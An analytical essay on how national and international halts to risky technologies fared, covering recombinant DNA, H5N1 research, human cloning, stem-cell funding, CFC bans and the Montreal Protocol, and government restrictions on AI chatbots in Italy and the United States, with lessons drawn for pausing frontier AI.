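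Genentech, a company Boyer had helped to found, won that race in August 1978, using genes that chemists had assembled from scratch. According to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*, the Harvard team faced more legal restrictions because it worked with cloned genes. The rules may therefore have steered the work towards a method they barely covered, and towards a private company.

The best example of an experiment done abroad under lighter rules comes from France. In 1977 Lennart Philipson and Pierre Tiollais got permission to clone pieces of a common virus in a P3 laboratory, when Americans needed a stricter P4 laboratory for the same work. That December a British scientist told an NIH hearing that Europeans were already doing studies that American rules still delayed, and the New York Times reported his remarks. In January 1978 NIH and EMBO held a joint workshop on the risks of such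 experiments. By the end of that year NIH had relaxed its guidelines and shifted the burden of proof to anyone who wanted special precautions.

Hardly any work had left the United States by then, but the prospect that more would leave was enough to get the American rules relaxed. That prospect would have existed even if the danger had been real. In this case, the evidence favoured relaxing the rules. EMBO's own test found that none of its hybrid molecules infected mouse cells more readily than the original virus DNA did, and most infected them much less readily. By November 1980 nobody had asked to use the highest level of containment in Heidelberg.

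### Influenza: a year's pause, then a funding pause

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The natural virus had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely passed from one person to another. An American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave the details out of the published papers. On 20 January 2012, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They later extended the pause to a year.

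The researchers went on testing how well natural strains spread, and they published what they had already found. The advisory board withdrew most of its objections after the researchers revised their two papers, and both appeared in mid-2012. A rival could therefore read about which mutations to look for during the pause.

In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over for countries that had settled their rules. The United States had not, so American laboratories, and foreign laboratories with American funding, were to wait. This gave laboratories funded from elsewhere a short advantage. That May a team in Harbin, China, reported that hybrids of H5N1 and a human influenza virus had spread through the air between guinea pigs. We can't tell from the publication date when the experiments took place, but other laboratories clearly had the skill and interest to do such work.

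The second halt followed accidents in American government laboratories. In the summer of 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that it might have exposed staff to live anthrax and that it had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments that might make the influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or help them spread between mammals through the air. These experiments are a type of gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new or stronger abilities. The White House also asked researchers with existing grants or private money to stop such work voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, and NIH later let ten of them continue. In December 2017 NIH lifted the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals.

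No other large funder appears to have matched the American pause. It could apply to foreign laboratories only through American grants, and even then its coverage depended largely on how the restricted research was defined. In 2016 NIH reviewed a grant under which the Wuhan Institute of Virology built hybrid bat coronaviruses, and decided that the pause did not apply. It is still disputed whether the Covid-19 pandemic began with a laboratory accident, but the suspicion that it did made this kind of research a political issue in the United States.

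### The American rules since May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The order also gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace a 2024 policy that was due to take effect on 6 May (Congressional Research Service, *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). In May and June NIH published instructions on ending or suspending such projects (NIH, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, 2026). But the 120-day deadline passed in September without a new policy, and Reason (2025) reported signs that NIH was still funding risky work on viruses.

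The United States Government (2026) issued the policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible, helping it resist a vaccine or drug, and recreating an extinct agent. Agencies may not fund an experiment that aims at one of these outcomes, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if serious harm to society could follow. If the outcome is only a possibility, an independent body must review the project first. Agencies also may not fund any life sciences research in "countries of concern". An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers declare that the rules do not apply to them.

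Purely computational work is exempt, even if it produces designs for new agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. Privately funded research is a larger gap. An institution that receives federal funds must report dangerous research that others pay for, but one that receives none is only "strongly encouraged" to apply similar checks, and a footnote acknowledges that stopping such research altogether would take new legislation. The policy still calls for a worldwide end to this research, whoever pays for it, so a foreign government could fairly answer that the United States has not yet banned it at home.

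As of October 2026, much of this has not yet been implemented. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to publish their own guidance, and until then the May 2025 suspension remains in force, even for projects that the new review might allow.

### Human cloning: agreement on the core, no treaty

To clone an animal, scientists put one individual's genetic material into an egg cell, which grows into an embryo. In reproductive cloning, they aim for a birth. In therapeutic cloning, they destroy the embryo after a few days by removing its stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. After Scottish researchers cloned the sheep Dolly in 1996, many countries banned cloning people. Britain licensed therapeutic cloning and China permitted it under controls, while Germany banned both kinds.

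In August 2001 France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty that would ban only reproductive cloning. Germany would not have had to change anything at home, and every country would have remained free to adopt stricter rules. The treaty looked easy to agree on, and the Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban* reports that all members agreed on its terms.

The United States, Costa Rica and others wanted to ban therapeutic cloning too. They argued that a treaty banning only reproductive cloning would in effect approve of creating embryos in order to destroy them. They also thought such a treaty would be unenforceable, because once laboratories were making cloned embryos, nobody could be sure that a doctor would not implant one. In the autumn of 2003, a resolution for the total ban had more than 40 sponsors, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee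 on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Fourteen states, including Britain, China, Japan and Belgium, sponsored a rival text that would have banned reproductive cloning and let each country decide about other forms.

Neither text came to a vote. On 6 November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Islamic states, moved to postpone the matter for two years, and the motion passed 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions. The General Assembly shortened the delay to one year. In November 2004 the members, still divided, gave up on a treaty and settled for a declaration.

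The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life. This can be read as a call for a total ban or for a ban only on the forms that the reader thinks violate those principles, and South Africa's delegate thought the ambiguity was deliberate. The declaration is not legally binding, and the states that voted for it made up 44 percent of the UN's membership.

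The votes did not always match countries' own laws. Germany voted for the declaration and France against it, so the two countries that had started the process ended on opposite sides. Spain had sponsored the total ban in 2003 but voted against the declaration after a change of government in 2004. Norway banned both reproductive and therapeutic cloning but still voted no, because there was no consensus. Britain, China, India and South Korea announced that they would continue therapeutic cloning. Several states that voted no repeated that they opposed reproductive cloning.

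### How differences in scope blocked the treaty

Each camp could have signed its own draft and given up almost nothing. Britain already forbade reproductive cloning, so the narrow treaty would have changed nothing there, but the total ban would have shut laboratories it had just licensed. Most of the states behind the total ban had no such laboratories. Their difficulty with the narrow treaty was moral, because they would have been signing a text that tolerated the destruction of embryos.

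| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that allowed therapeutic cloning | Narrow treaty | No treaty | Total ban |
| States that wanted a total ban | Total ban | No treaty | Narrow treaty |

With these preferences, there is no treaty that both camps prefer to having none, even though both want to forbid reproductive cloning. The table may make the second camp look more sincere than it was. Some of its members may have preferred the narrow treaty to nothing and held out because they hoped to use the popular ban to get the unpopular one passed. The speeches cannot settle this, since a bluffing state would say the same things as a sincere one. Britain's delegate blamed the "intransigence" of those who would not let others decide for themselves, and Costa Rica's delegate blamed a small group that rejected any mention of human life.

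The two sides also risked little by failing to agree, because nobody knew how to clone a person safely, hardly anyone wanted to, and national laws already covered many of the places where it might happen. One side might have given way if a cloned child had been a year away. There has still been no confirmed birth of a cloned human, although Chinese scientists announced cloned monkeys in 2018.

The United States was asking other countries to agree to a total ban while Congress was having the same dispute at home. The House of Representatives voted for a total ban in 2001 and again in 2003, a rival Senate bill would have banned only reproductive cloning, and neither became law.

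People campaigning to restrain AI are similarly divided between those who want to pace development and those who, like Soares, want nobody to build the most dangerous systems. Both sides would probably support a rule against building those systems. The cloning talks suggest writing that rule separately, before either side makes it conditional on its other demands.

### The stem-cell funding limits of 2001

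Congress had often withheld money from research on embryos, knowing that the work would continue with private funds. Cook-Deegan cites a 1988 congressional study that concluded the government had lost its most direct means of influencing the research by doing so. Research on test-tube fertilisation continued in private centres, where government funders could not observe it.

On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to lines, or continuously growing cultures, that already existed on that day. He said there were more than 60 such lines, but only about 20 proved usable. Private companies and the states could still fund research on newer lines, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem-cell research. President Obama lifted the federal limits in March 2009.

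Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). They compared American papers that built on the founding work in the field with papers on similar subjects that the limits did not affect, before and after 2001. American output was 35 to 40 percent below the level they would have expected, and most of the shortfall came in the first two years or so. Researchers at the richest universities, and those who worked with foreign partners, then made up much of the shortfall by finding other money, but the limits hurt scientists who had no other funding.

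In 2008, the policy researcher Aaron Levine found that Britain, Israel, China, Singapore and Australia produced more of the world's work on these cells than their record in comparable fields would predict, and that the United States produced less. This suggests leakage, but shares cannot establish it. Suppose the United States writes 50 of every 100 papers and then cuts its output by 40 percent, to 30. If other countries write no more papers than before, the total drops to 80 and the American share falls from 50 percent to 37.5 percent. Foreign shares rise although no work has moved. Some work surely did move, but neither study measures how much.

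### What separates the outcomes

| Halt | Did the leaders stop? | Cost | Could others check? | Did work reappear elsewhere? | Did others follow, and did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes | Seven months' delay for two types of experiment | Only through colleagues and publications | None known during the pause, a few projects later | Yes, worldwide, until common rules replaced it |
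| H5N1, 2012 | Yes, both leading teams | A year's delay | As in 1974 | None proven | The main laboratories signed; it ended after a year |
| American gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Yes | 21 projects, later 11 | Grants yes, private work no | Not measured | No; lifted after three years |
| National bans on reproductive cloning | Nobody could do it yet | Almost nothing | Laws yes, laboratories no | No confirmed case | Many national bans, no treaty |
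| American stem-cell funding, 2001 | Yes | Output 35–40 percent below expectation | Grants yes, private work no | Yes, with private and state money; abroad uncertain | Little sign of it; lifted in 2009 |

The two pauses that held internationally were ones that researchers had imposed on themselves. The researchers could name the experiments they meant in a paragraph, and nearly everyone able to do the work either signed or knew someone who had. In the cloning talks, 191 governments had to agree, most of them with no cloning research, and the wording had to satisfy people who disagreed about what an embryo is. Both scientific pauses also had an early date for a decision. The H5N1 researchers kept extending theirs, which suggests that it is easier to get people to stop for 60 days several times than for a year at once.

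People who doubt that AI companies could repeat this usually point to commercial interest. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*, published in September 2026, credits Asilomar with keeping research from outrunning safety, but warns that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may. The insulin race only partly supports this warning. Researchers pursuing a valuable product looked for methods and places with lighter rules, and European competition helped loosen the rules. But Ullrich destroyed the first cloned mammalian gene and repeated the experiment with an inferior plasmid, and Gilbert travelled overseas to use a laboratory that met the standard.

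Both depended on public institutions for their work, and NIH could take away their grants. Frontier AI companies raise money from investors and customers. To have the same power over them, a government would need a law or control over something else they depend on, such as chips.

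## Ozone: national aerosol bans and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are stable, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used to cool refrigerators, blow foam, clean electronics and push hairspray out of cans. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway banned most CFC aerosols in the late 1970s. Unlike recombinant DNA in 1974, CFCs were already a large business, and producers elsewhere could keep selling them. The European Community (EC), the forerunner of the European Union, took much weaker measures. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and every member of the United Nations now belongs to it.

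CFCs damage the ozone layer because they do not break down near the ground. They drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine, and the chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed this theory in 1974. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and harms crops. CFCs last for decades and winds spread them around the globe, so the ozone over Stockholm depends on what the whole world releases. As in Hoel's model, a country that cuts alone pays the full cost and shares the benefit with everyone.

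### The bans of the late 1970s

Spray cans were the obvious place to start cutting CFC use. In 1974 they accounted for 62 percent of American use of the two main CFCs, CFC-11 and CFC-12, according to Bohm in *Controlling Refrigerant Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons*. Other propellants were cheap, and many customers had already turned against CFCs. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, and other big companies did the same, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) in *There's Money in the Air*. Three federal agencies issued a national ban in March 1978, which began to take effect that October.

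Sweden announced its ban in January 1978, but EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15 [1978]* (1978) gives June 1979 as its planned start date. Canada at first relied on a voluntary reduction while it worked on rules, and Norway also adopted a ban.

In 1980 the EC told its members to cut aerosol use by 30 percent from the 1976 level and not to add production capacity. This required very little, since aerosol sales in 1981 were already 34.4 percent below 1976, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1982)307* (1982). The memorandum advised against going further while the science was uncertain. European governments also had exporters to protect, and the American ban had just weakened those exporters' main competitors.

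### What happened to world production

Output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from 813,000 tonnes in 1974 to 599,000 in 1982, then rose to 807,000 by 1987, according to producers' reports totalled in AFEAS's *Annual Global Fluorocarbon Production*. The figures exclude companies that did not report. About half of the fall occurred by 1977, before any of the national bans took effect, so the bans can account for only part of it, although some companies probably switched early because they expected a ban.

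The recovery came from other uses. The table adds together sales of both gases, in thousands of tonnes, from UNFCCC's *CFC-12 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002) and *CFC-11 Sales by End-Use Category* (2002).

| Use | 1976 | 1982 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerosols | 432 | 208 | 224 |
| Foams | 112 | 177 | 253 |
| Refrigeration and air conditioning | 155 | 180 | 224 |
| Other | 52 | 34 | 47 |
| Total | 751 | 599 | 749 |

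Between 1976 and 1986, CFC use in aerosols fell by 208,000 tonnes, while all other uses grew by 206,000 tonnes. Electronics makers were also buying far more of a third gas, CFC-113, to clean circuit boards. Including CFC-113, the world made more CFCs in 1986 than at the 1974 peak.

Most of this growth was not leakage, because people would have bought more refrigerators and insulation anyway. Without the bans, the total would have been higher. But some of the growth may have been leakage, because American producers had lost their aerosol customers and had idle factories. Maxwell and Briscoe found that this kept CFC prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. Cheap CFCs gave foam and refrigerator makers little reason to use less.

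Production also shifted between countries. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market. By 1986 the EC made 440,000 tonnes of CFCs a year and the United States 300,000, according to industry estimates in Hansard's *HC Deb 02 December 1987 vol 123 cc629-30W* (1987). European companies gained share mainly because American output fell. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(1985)644* (1985) show that European exports of the two main gases rose 24 percent from their 1976 level, or about 20,000 tonnes, by the early 1980s, while total European sales of these gases stayed below their 1976 level. The extra exports equal only about a tenth of the worldwide fall in aerosol use.

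### From Vienna to Montreal

Governments discussed CFCs in Washington in 1977 and in Bonn in 1978, but pressure for a treaty then weakened. Estimates of eventual ozone loss dropped from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, and DuPont, the world's largest CFC maker, stopped paying for research on substitutes. The aerosol ban also reduced the pressure. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the American public lost interest once spray cans no longer used CFCs.

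In the negotiations that led to the Vienna Convention of March 1985, the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide cut in aerosols, while the EC proposed a limit on production capacity. Each plan would have required almost no change from its sponsors, because the first group had already banned aerosols and the EC had spare capacity. The two sides did not agree, so the convention set no limits on CFCs and only created a framework for further talks.

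Two months later British scientists reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Nobody had predicted this "hole", and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine from industry was the cause. In 1986 two DuPont scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would deplete the ozone layer under almost any assumption, and that September the company publicly supported international limits. West Germany, under pressure from its environmental movement, changed sides in the same year.

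The American government was still divided. In early 1987 the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and other officials reopened the debate over scientific evidence and economic damage, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024). The State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which wanted strong controls, prevailed, probably in part because the largest producer no longer objected to a treaty.

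The United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. They agreed to cut CFCs to half their 1986 level by 1998 and to freeze production of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, in 1992. Benedick (2005), the American negotiator, testified that the Senate approved the protocol unanimously.

### What the early bans contributed

The bans showed that spray cans worked without CFCs, which made it easier for other countries to cut their use. Kelsey (2014), in *The Green Spiral*, reports that by late 1988 Britain expected to reach the 50 percent target a decade early, largely by removing CFCs from aerosols. The United States had already made this easy cut in 1978, but the protocol counted reductions from 1986, so Americans received no credit for it and had to find their 50 percent in refrigerators, foams and electronics. This illustrates Hoel's warning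 that an early cut can worsen a country's position in later talks.

The aerosol ban did much less to promote the other substitutes. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s, but they were toxic or expensive. The company expected the new chemicals to sell for five to ten times the price of CFC-11 and CFC-12, and nobody would pay more while CFCs were legal, so only regulation could create a market for them.

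American producers also wanted their foreign competitors under the same rules. They had already lost sales to one domestic ban, and by 1986 the EPA was discussing an 85 percent cut. DuPont preferred a moderate treaty to a strict American law, as long as the treaty gave European producers no advantage. The threat of a second unilateral halt therefore did more to build industry support for the treaty than the first halt had. Bills before Congress in 1987 would have restricted imports from countries without similar controls. It is hard to say how much these bills influenced European governments, because they came so soon after the discovery of the ozone hole and Germany's change of position.

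The timing suggests that science was the more important cause. European governments knew about the American ban for seven years without copying it, then agreed to a treaty within two and a half years of the report on the ozone hole, before anyone had proved what caused the hole. Stronger evidence came from aircraft measurements in late 1987 and from a scientific panel in March 1988, which found that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere as well. Within a week of the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

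Low costs made it easier to act on the evidence. CFCs were a small part of the price of a refrigerator, so even an expensive substitute barely changed what the customer paid. Some users needed no substitute gas. Electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that required no cleaning, and DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business as a result.

Kelsey puts more weight on industry. She argues that a first, weak regulation leads companies to invest in substitutes, and that they then want stricter rules to protect the investment. By the next round of talks, in London in 1990, DuPont had spent nearly $250 million on substitutes, the British producer ICI was building a plant for one of them, and Britain had gone from opposing controls to supporting them. France, whose producer Atochem had invested little, remained reluctant even though it had seen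 the same scientific findings that people usually credit for Britain's change. West Germany does not fit the pattern, since its government moved before its industry did.

The evidence for Kelsey's process is strongest after 1987, when the rules applied to all the main producers. The purely national bans of 1978 did not start the process. American research on substitutes stopped a few years later, and European companies kept their existing business.

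### What held the agreement together

The protocol restricts trade with countries outside it. From 1990 its members could no longer import CFCs from non-members, and they later stopped importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A non-member could escape these restrictions by showing that it kept to the protocol's limits. A producer therefore gained little by moving its factory to a country outside the treaty, since it could not sell the output to members. Each new member also shrank the market left to non-members. Some proposals for AI agreements borrow the idea of restricting trade with non-members.

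Trade rules alone would have been harsh on poor countries, which had done little to cause the problem. Industrialised countries used more than 80 percent of CFCs, but use was growing quickly elsewhere, and China and India had not joined. The protocol gave developing countries with low consumption ten extra years to meet each limit. At the London meeting, industrialised countries also agreed to create a fund to pay the additional cost of switching. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if China and India took part. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

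The members also designed the protocol to become stricter. They meet regularly to review the science, and they can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered without every parliament having to ratify the change. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000. In early 1992 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would stop by the end of 1995, and that November the other industrialised members accepted the same date. This is one of the fastest responses to a unilateral step among the cases so far, and it happened inside a treaty, after the main producers had invested in replacements. Reported production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell from 797,000 tonnes in 1988 to 34,000 in 2000.

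### The unexpected CFC-11 of 2018

All countries were supposed to stop making CFCs by 2010, except for a few exempt uses. Old foam and refrigerators would continue to leak CFC-11, but less each year. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that its concentration in the air fell only half as fast after 2012 as in the previous decade. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or 25 percent, although governments had reported almost no production since 2006. Changes in atmospheric circulation might account for up to half of the apparent increase, but not all of it, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a new source in the north. Air rich in CFC-11 had begun to reach Hawaii together with other industrial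 chemicals from eastern Asia.

Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) traced at least 40 to 60 percent of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China in *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*. They took frequent measurements at stations in South Korea and Japan, and used weather models to trace polluted air back to its source. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with most of the increase around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had meanwhile found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 among Chinese foam makers, according to its article *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*.

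Emissions then fell sharply. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) gives these averages, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| | 2008–2012 | Peak years from 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | 56 | 70 | 52 |
| Eastern China | 7 | 15 | 5 |

The episode was mostly a success. Scientists caught a violation that national reports had not disclosed, the Chinese authorities acted, and the ozone layer's recovery was not seriously delayed. But the violation had gone on for about five years before anyone published evidence of it. Measurements of related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China was already declining during 2017–2018, so some producers may have stopped before the first paper appeared in May 2018. Eastern China accounts for about 60 percent of the later drop in emissions, with a wide margin of error. Nobody has traced the rest, because large parts of the world have no suitable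 measuring stations nearby. Foam made with the banned chemical during those years will also keep leaking it.

Some doubts remain. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* reports continuing emissions of carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. These emissions do not prove that anyone is making CFCs, since factories may still use carbon tetrachloride to produce other chemicals.

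### The five questions, and where AI differs

The United States was a leading CFC producer when it banned CFC aerosols, with DuPont alone holding nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity. Canada, Sweden and Norway were minor users. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated the CFC business, and each could hope for a share of the market for substitutes. Similarly, only a few developers can train frontier AI models, but open-weight models let many others offer similar capabilities, and a deal among the leading developers would not bind those others.

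The ban cost American producers a good deal but consumers almost nothing, because spray cans worked just as well with another propellant. Frontier AI has no equally good substitute. Older or narrower models can do some of the same work, but halting development would mean giving up further improvements.

Other countries could see the American ban in the law and in what shops sold. Later, they could check one another's compliance by sampling the air, as a few monitoring stations did for CFC-11. An AI training run releases no distinctive gas, so an AI agreement would need inspectors or monitored chips to check compliance.

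Foreign producers replaced little of the lost aerosol business, partly because CFCs were expensive to ship relative to their price and companies made them close to their customers. AI services cross borders at almost no cost, and customers can switch suppliers in an afternoon. A unilateral AI ban could therefore send much more business abroad, unless governments restrict foreign services or the rival depends on the leader's models.

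A few small countries adopted similar bans at about the same time, the EC adopted a weak version, and the Montreal Protocol came nine years after the American ban. The treaty has lasted because it became more attractive to the companies it restricted. DuPont gave up a product that hardly made money and expected to earn more from its replacements. Maxwell and Briscoe call this a coalition of "the green and the greedy". An AI company that stopped developing frontier models would give up the product its investors are paying for and have nothing more profitable to sell.

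## National restrictions on AI services: Italy in 2023 and the United States in 2026

Italy's data protection authority cut off ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023 over its handling of personal data. The US Commerce Department cut off two Anthropic models for less than three weeks in 2026 on national security grounds. The Italian order led to joint work by European regulators within two weeks, while the American order ended in an arrangement between only the US government and Anthropic.

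### The Italian order against ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI confirmed that paying subscribers' names, email addresses and some card details might also have been visible. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, opened an investigation. On 30 March its president issued an emergency order on his own authority, and the full board ratified it nine days later.

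The Garante gave four reasons, which it restated in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024*. It said OpenAI had not properly told people that it was collecting their data and had no legal basis for training its models on that data. It also said that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and that OpenAI did not check users' ages, although it intended the service for people over 13.

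The authority acted under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which lets a national authority temporarily limit a company's use of personal data. In a press statement reprinted by VareseNews (2023), it announced a stop to ChatGPT until the service complied with privacy rules, but the order covered only the processing of data about people in Italy. OpenAI could hardly run a chatbot there without processing what users typed, so it blocked access from Italy and offered to cooperate, as the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

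OpenAI's managers met the board by video on 5 April and then asked it to lift the order. On 11 April the board agreed to suspend the order on nine conditions, which Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) lists in Italian and English. OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April. It reported on 28 April that it had done so, and Italians regained access that day.

### What OpenAI changed

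OpenAI published a notice about how it used personal data in training and showed new users a link to it before they registered. It also added a form that let people object to the use of their data. The authority had required this only for people connecting from Italy, but OpenAI offered the form to users across Europe, so the Italian order changed the service in countries that had issued no order.

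Other changes were modest. New users had to enter a date of birth, but a child could enter a false one. OpenAI was still looking for a way to correct false statements about people, and meanwhile invited them to send in requests. To train on personal data, it chose "legitimate interest", a legal basis that allows a company to use such data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. It could therefore continue training as long as people could object.

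The remaining two conditions took longer. In September OpenAI chose an outside company, Yoti, to verify ages, partly by estimating them from selfies, with an average error of 1.79 years. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign and agree on its content with the authority. It bought newspaper space without that agreement, and the authority objected.

### What the block did to Italian programmers

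In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky used the sudden block to measure how much programmers depended on ChatGPT. They followed about 36,000 people in Italy, Austria, France and Spain who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared four working days before the block with four after it, then subtracted the change in the other three countries from the change in Italy to remove the effect of anything that affected all four equally, such as the approach of Easter.

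They found no significant effect on output overall. On an average day, 23 percent of users produced something, and the block raised this share by an estimated 0.6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 2.1, so a drop of more than about 4 percent in the share of active users is unlikely. However, Italians became less likely to close issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks on a project.

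Less experienced users, those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, briefly did better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing something on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The effect peaked two days after the block and then shrank. One possible explanation is that ChatGPT's code was often wrong in ways beginners didn't notice. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect. Another is that ChatGPT distracted people. The finding that only beginners benefited is somewhat fragile, because output rises for all users combined when the calculation leaves out separate time trends for Italy and the other countries.

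*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a first draft since replaced by the 2024 paper, reported that output fell by about 50 percent for two working days. That figure came from about 8,000 users and applied only to software releases by people who listed an employer or other organisation. Such releases were rare, with an average 2.4 percent chance of one on a given day, and that chance fell by 1.2 percentage points. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the block, found that productivity fell by 8.7 percent immediately afterwards. These results differ so much that one can say only that any harm to programmers was probably small and brief.

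Italy's block was easy to get around. On the first working day, Italian searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make users appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher on Google's 100-point scale than Kreitmeir and Raschky predicted from trends in other EU countries. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, was about 9 percent higher that week. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's models. The study therefore measures the effect of a partial block on an early product, and a complete block today would probably disrupt programmers' work much more.

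### The European task force

Under the GDPR, a company normally deals mostly with the data protection authority of the EU country where it has its main European office. OpenAI had no such office in the spring of 2023, so every national authority could act against it separately. These authorities sit on the European Data Protection Board, which set up a ChatGPT task force on 13 April, two weeks after the Italian order, to share information about possible enforcement. Spain's authority, which had asked the board to discuss ChatGPT, opened its own investigation the same day.

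No other EU country blocked ChatGPT, and the task force did not issue a joint order. In May 2024 it published the authorities' shared preliminary views, including that a developer cannot excuse a breach by claiming that compliance is technically impossible. By then OpenAI's Irish subsidiary had become responsible for European users, which made the Irish authority the lead regulator. Other authorities could still act alone in urgent cases, but Italy could no longer act as freely as it had in 2023.

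The Garante continued its own case about OpenAI's earlier conduct. In December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine and ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate, saying it was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue in the period concerned, and challenged it in court. That implies revenue of less than €1 million, so losing Italy alone would have cost OpenAI little. The prospect of similar orders across Europe was probably a stronger reason to cooperate.

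The task force formed quickly because its members had shared a law for years. Italy only had to persuade them to consider how to apply that law, not to adopt a new one. The countries that banned CFC aerosols in the 1970s had no such law to build on.

### DeepSeek in 2025

Italy tried the same method against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose chatbot became popular around the world in January 2025. The Garante asked the companies behind it what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They answered that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the authority ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy.

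Several governments acted over the next few months, for different reasons. South Korea's privacy regulator had new downloads of the app suspended in February, and they resumed in April after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms. In June Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Australia and Taiwan banned DeepSeek from government devices, citing security. The European board widened its ChatGPT task force in February to cover enforcing privacy law on AI in general, but it did not agree on a common ban.

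It is hard to know how much of this was due to Italy, since all these governments were reacting to the same popular app. The case shows how much the effect of such an order depends on the company. OpenAI accepted the Italian authority's jurisdiction and negotiated, while DeepSeek denied that the authority had jurisdiction. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so people in Italy could download a model and run it without sending any data to the company.

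### The American order of June 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards. Anthropic's chatbot passed certain questions about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. On 12 June, days after the release, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a private letter requiring it to get permission before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever that person was, according to Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*.

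The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for all customers, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

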